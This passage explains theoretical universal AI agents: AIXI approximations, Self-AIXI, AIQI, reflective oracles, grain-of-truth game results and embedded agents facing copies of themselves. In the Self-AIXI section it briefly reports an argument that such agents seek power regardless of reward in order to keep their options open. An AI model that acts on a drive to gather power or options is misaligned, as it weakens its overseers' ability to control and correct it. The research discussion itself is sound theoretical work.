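This short memory makes the agent much less general than AIXI. AIXI can consider a world in which a door opens in cycle 5,000 because of a button pressed in cycle 12, but no tree of this depth can represent it. The guarantees cover only environments whose percepts depend in a fixed way on a limited number of recent cycles. The argument for nearly optimal behaviour also requires that every mistake can be undone, and Veness and colleagues admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. The agent keeps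 only the universal machine's preference for short descriptions, and the choice of machine is replaced by a choice of how to encode trees.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which avoids searching for the best plan by learning to predict its own behaviour. It keeps one mixture of environments, ξ, and another of policies, ζ, and updates the second whenever it observes its own action. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, write its estimate of an action's value as

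$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q_\nu^\pi(h,a),$$

where ω and w are the posterior probabilities of the policies and environments, and $Q_\nu^\pi(h,a)$ is the value of taking a now and following π afterwards in the environment ν. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest estimate. It optimises only its next action and assumes that it will then behave as predicted. If the new action is an improvement, its predictions about itself change, and it can improve on those in turn.

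The toy machine shows how this can go wrong. With three cycles left, AIXI preferred t, worth 10/7, to s, worth 9/7. Suppose Self-AIXI is sure that it will take s in both later cycles. Then s is still worth 9/7, but t is worth only

$$\tfrac27\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac57\cdot\tfrac45=\tfrac87,$$

because the agent doesn't expect to make use of what it would learn. It therefore takes s, as predicted, and the same reasoning leads it to take s in the last two cycles.

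Hayashi and Takahashi repeat the 2023 paper's claim that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's under suitable conditions. They also argue that such agents seek power even apart from reward, because they are driven to keep their options open. That argument depends on the convergence claim, but Kim and Lee write that the 2023 proof of it makes unjustified assumptions. They instead make the agent take random actions at a fixed rate, which brings it within a small margin of the best possible value if its mixtures contain the true environment and its own policy. Self-AIXI can use a universal machine for both mixtures, but its definition doesn't require one.

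### AIQI: predicting returns instead of percepts

AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, is the agent mentioned earlier that takes the action with the highest predicted reward and sometimes acts at random. It has no model of the environment and instead uses Bayes' rule to combine hypotheses that predict the return. The return is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rounded to one of M levels.

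A return becomes known only after H cycles. With H = 10, the latest return the agent can know in cycle 100 is the one from cycle 90. Kim and Lee therefore insert past returns into the history only once every N cycles, where N is at least H, and use N predictors in rotation so that one is ready in each cycle.

For any margin ε, one can provably set AIQI's parameters so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, with probability one, in every environment of the class. In the class of all computable environments, no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for margins below 1/4. For a discount of γ = 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, the proof's conditions allow a random action in one cycle out of 2,000, with 2,000 levels of return, H = 149 and N = 226.

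The random actions make this guarantee possible, but they also bring back the problem of traps. If the right button in the earlier two-button example is a trap, AIQI will eventually press it at random.

The proof also requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns. Those returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions, so one of the hypotheses has to describe the agent itself. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, explained below.

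AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from others. If it studied the records of a driver who often crashes on motorways, it would learn that motorways lead to low returns for that driver and might avoid them. AIXI would use the same records to learn how cars and roads behave, and could plan a better way to drive. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where some agent would learn to act optimally from the records. A universal machine can still supply AIQI's hypotheses, but its programs describe the agent's own future rewards instead of the world.

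### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than these environments, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not among them. If two copies of AIXI play a game against each other, each faces an opponent outside its hypotheses, and the theorems about its predictions no longer apply. Limiting the computing time does not remove the problem, because an agent that compares all environments computable within t steps needs far more than t steps itself.

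A related weakness is that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to alter the player's mind. In AIXI's hypotheses, nothing that happens in the environment can change the rule it uses to choose actions. But a robot's program runs on a chip that can overheat or be reprogrammed. Hutter pointed out in 2003 that a robot may also work perfectly until its battery is empty, which leaves it no time to learn from the mistake. He concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive.

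The most direct remedy is to apply Solomonoff's prior to actions and percepts together, so that the agent's hypotheses also explain its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. As described earlier, this variant can fail to learn a very simple environment if an adversary picks its actions. It is an open question whether it behaves well when it chooses its own actions.

### Reflective oracles

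Self-prediction is difficult because a program can query a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when necessary. Given a program, which may itself query the oracle, and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than p. If the program always produces an output, the oracle must answer correctly when that probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when it is exactly p.

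Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program will output a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

With such an oracle, AIXI's hypotheses can include environments that also use the oracle, and an agent that is optimal for this larger class is itself simple enough to belong to it. Wyeth and Hutter call the result reflective AIXI. The environment from the incomputability proof no longer leads to a contradiction. It can query the oracle about how the agent will act, but if the agent is indifferent between actions, the oracle answers at random, and its answer may not match what the agent does.

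Some reflective oracles are limit computable, though the oracle sounds even less realistic than AIXI. Reflective AIXI is therefore limit computable too, with a random element. No one has proved as good a result for the exact version of the original AIXI.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use these oracles to solve a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Players who learn by Bayes' rule come to predict one another if each assigns nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth. But the best response to a set of possible strategies often lies outside that set. Earlier solutions covered only small sets, and several theorems suggested that solutions for larger ones were impossible. The new set contains every computable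 strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set.

Matching pennies illustrates what the oracle does. One player wins if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player predicts the other and responds optimally, no fixed pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would always do better by switching. The only consistent solution is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

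Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who maximise expected reward come close to a Nash equilibrium if they play the same known game repeatedly. When the game is unknown, the theorem requires players to use Thompson sampling, because the limits on AIXI's exploration apply here too. The paper also constructs a version of Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

All the players have to use the same oracle, which in effect means agreeing in advance on one of the possible consistent solutions. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but point out that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what we could learn from it about an agent that improves its own program. Reflective AIXI can recognise equally powerful agents in its environment, but it still chooses its own actions from outside that environment.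 In 2012, Orseau and Ring made the agent entirely part of the environment, as a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think that this captures every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, replaces environments with universes. A universe is a hypothesis about everything, including the agent, so it predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's choices can then be evidence about the rest of the world, especially about other agents that resemble it.

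The paper's main example is the prisoner's dilemma played against an identical copy. Suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives nothing. AIXI treats its action as an intervention that has no bearing on the copy's simultaneous choice. Defecting yields more whatever the copy does, so AIXI defects. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's. If it expects the copy to make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so it cooperates if q is greater than 5/7.

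The universal prior supports this kind of reasoning. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000, so universes with similar agents start with far more weight. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Reflective oracles again ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in. The paper suggests its agents as a theoretical model for today's AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and percepts together.

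In the earlier example of the two gambling machines, treating one's own action as evidence is an error because the agent's press, unlike an experienced player's, does not depend on which machine it faces. When the agent faces an exact copy of itself, its action is connected to the copy's, and ignoring this makes its prediction worse. The paper regards cooperation as rational in that case, while causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, recommends defection.

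Knowing which connections are real is harder. The paper proves that its agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each responds optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent takes. An agent that always cooperates because it expects defection to be met with defection may never find out whether that is true.
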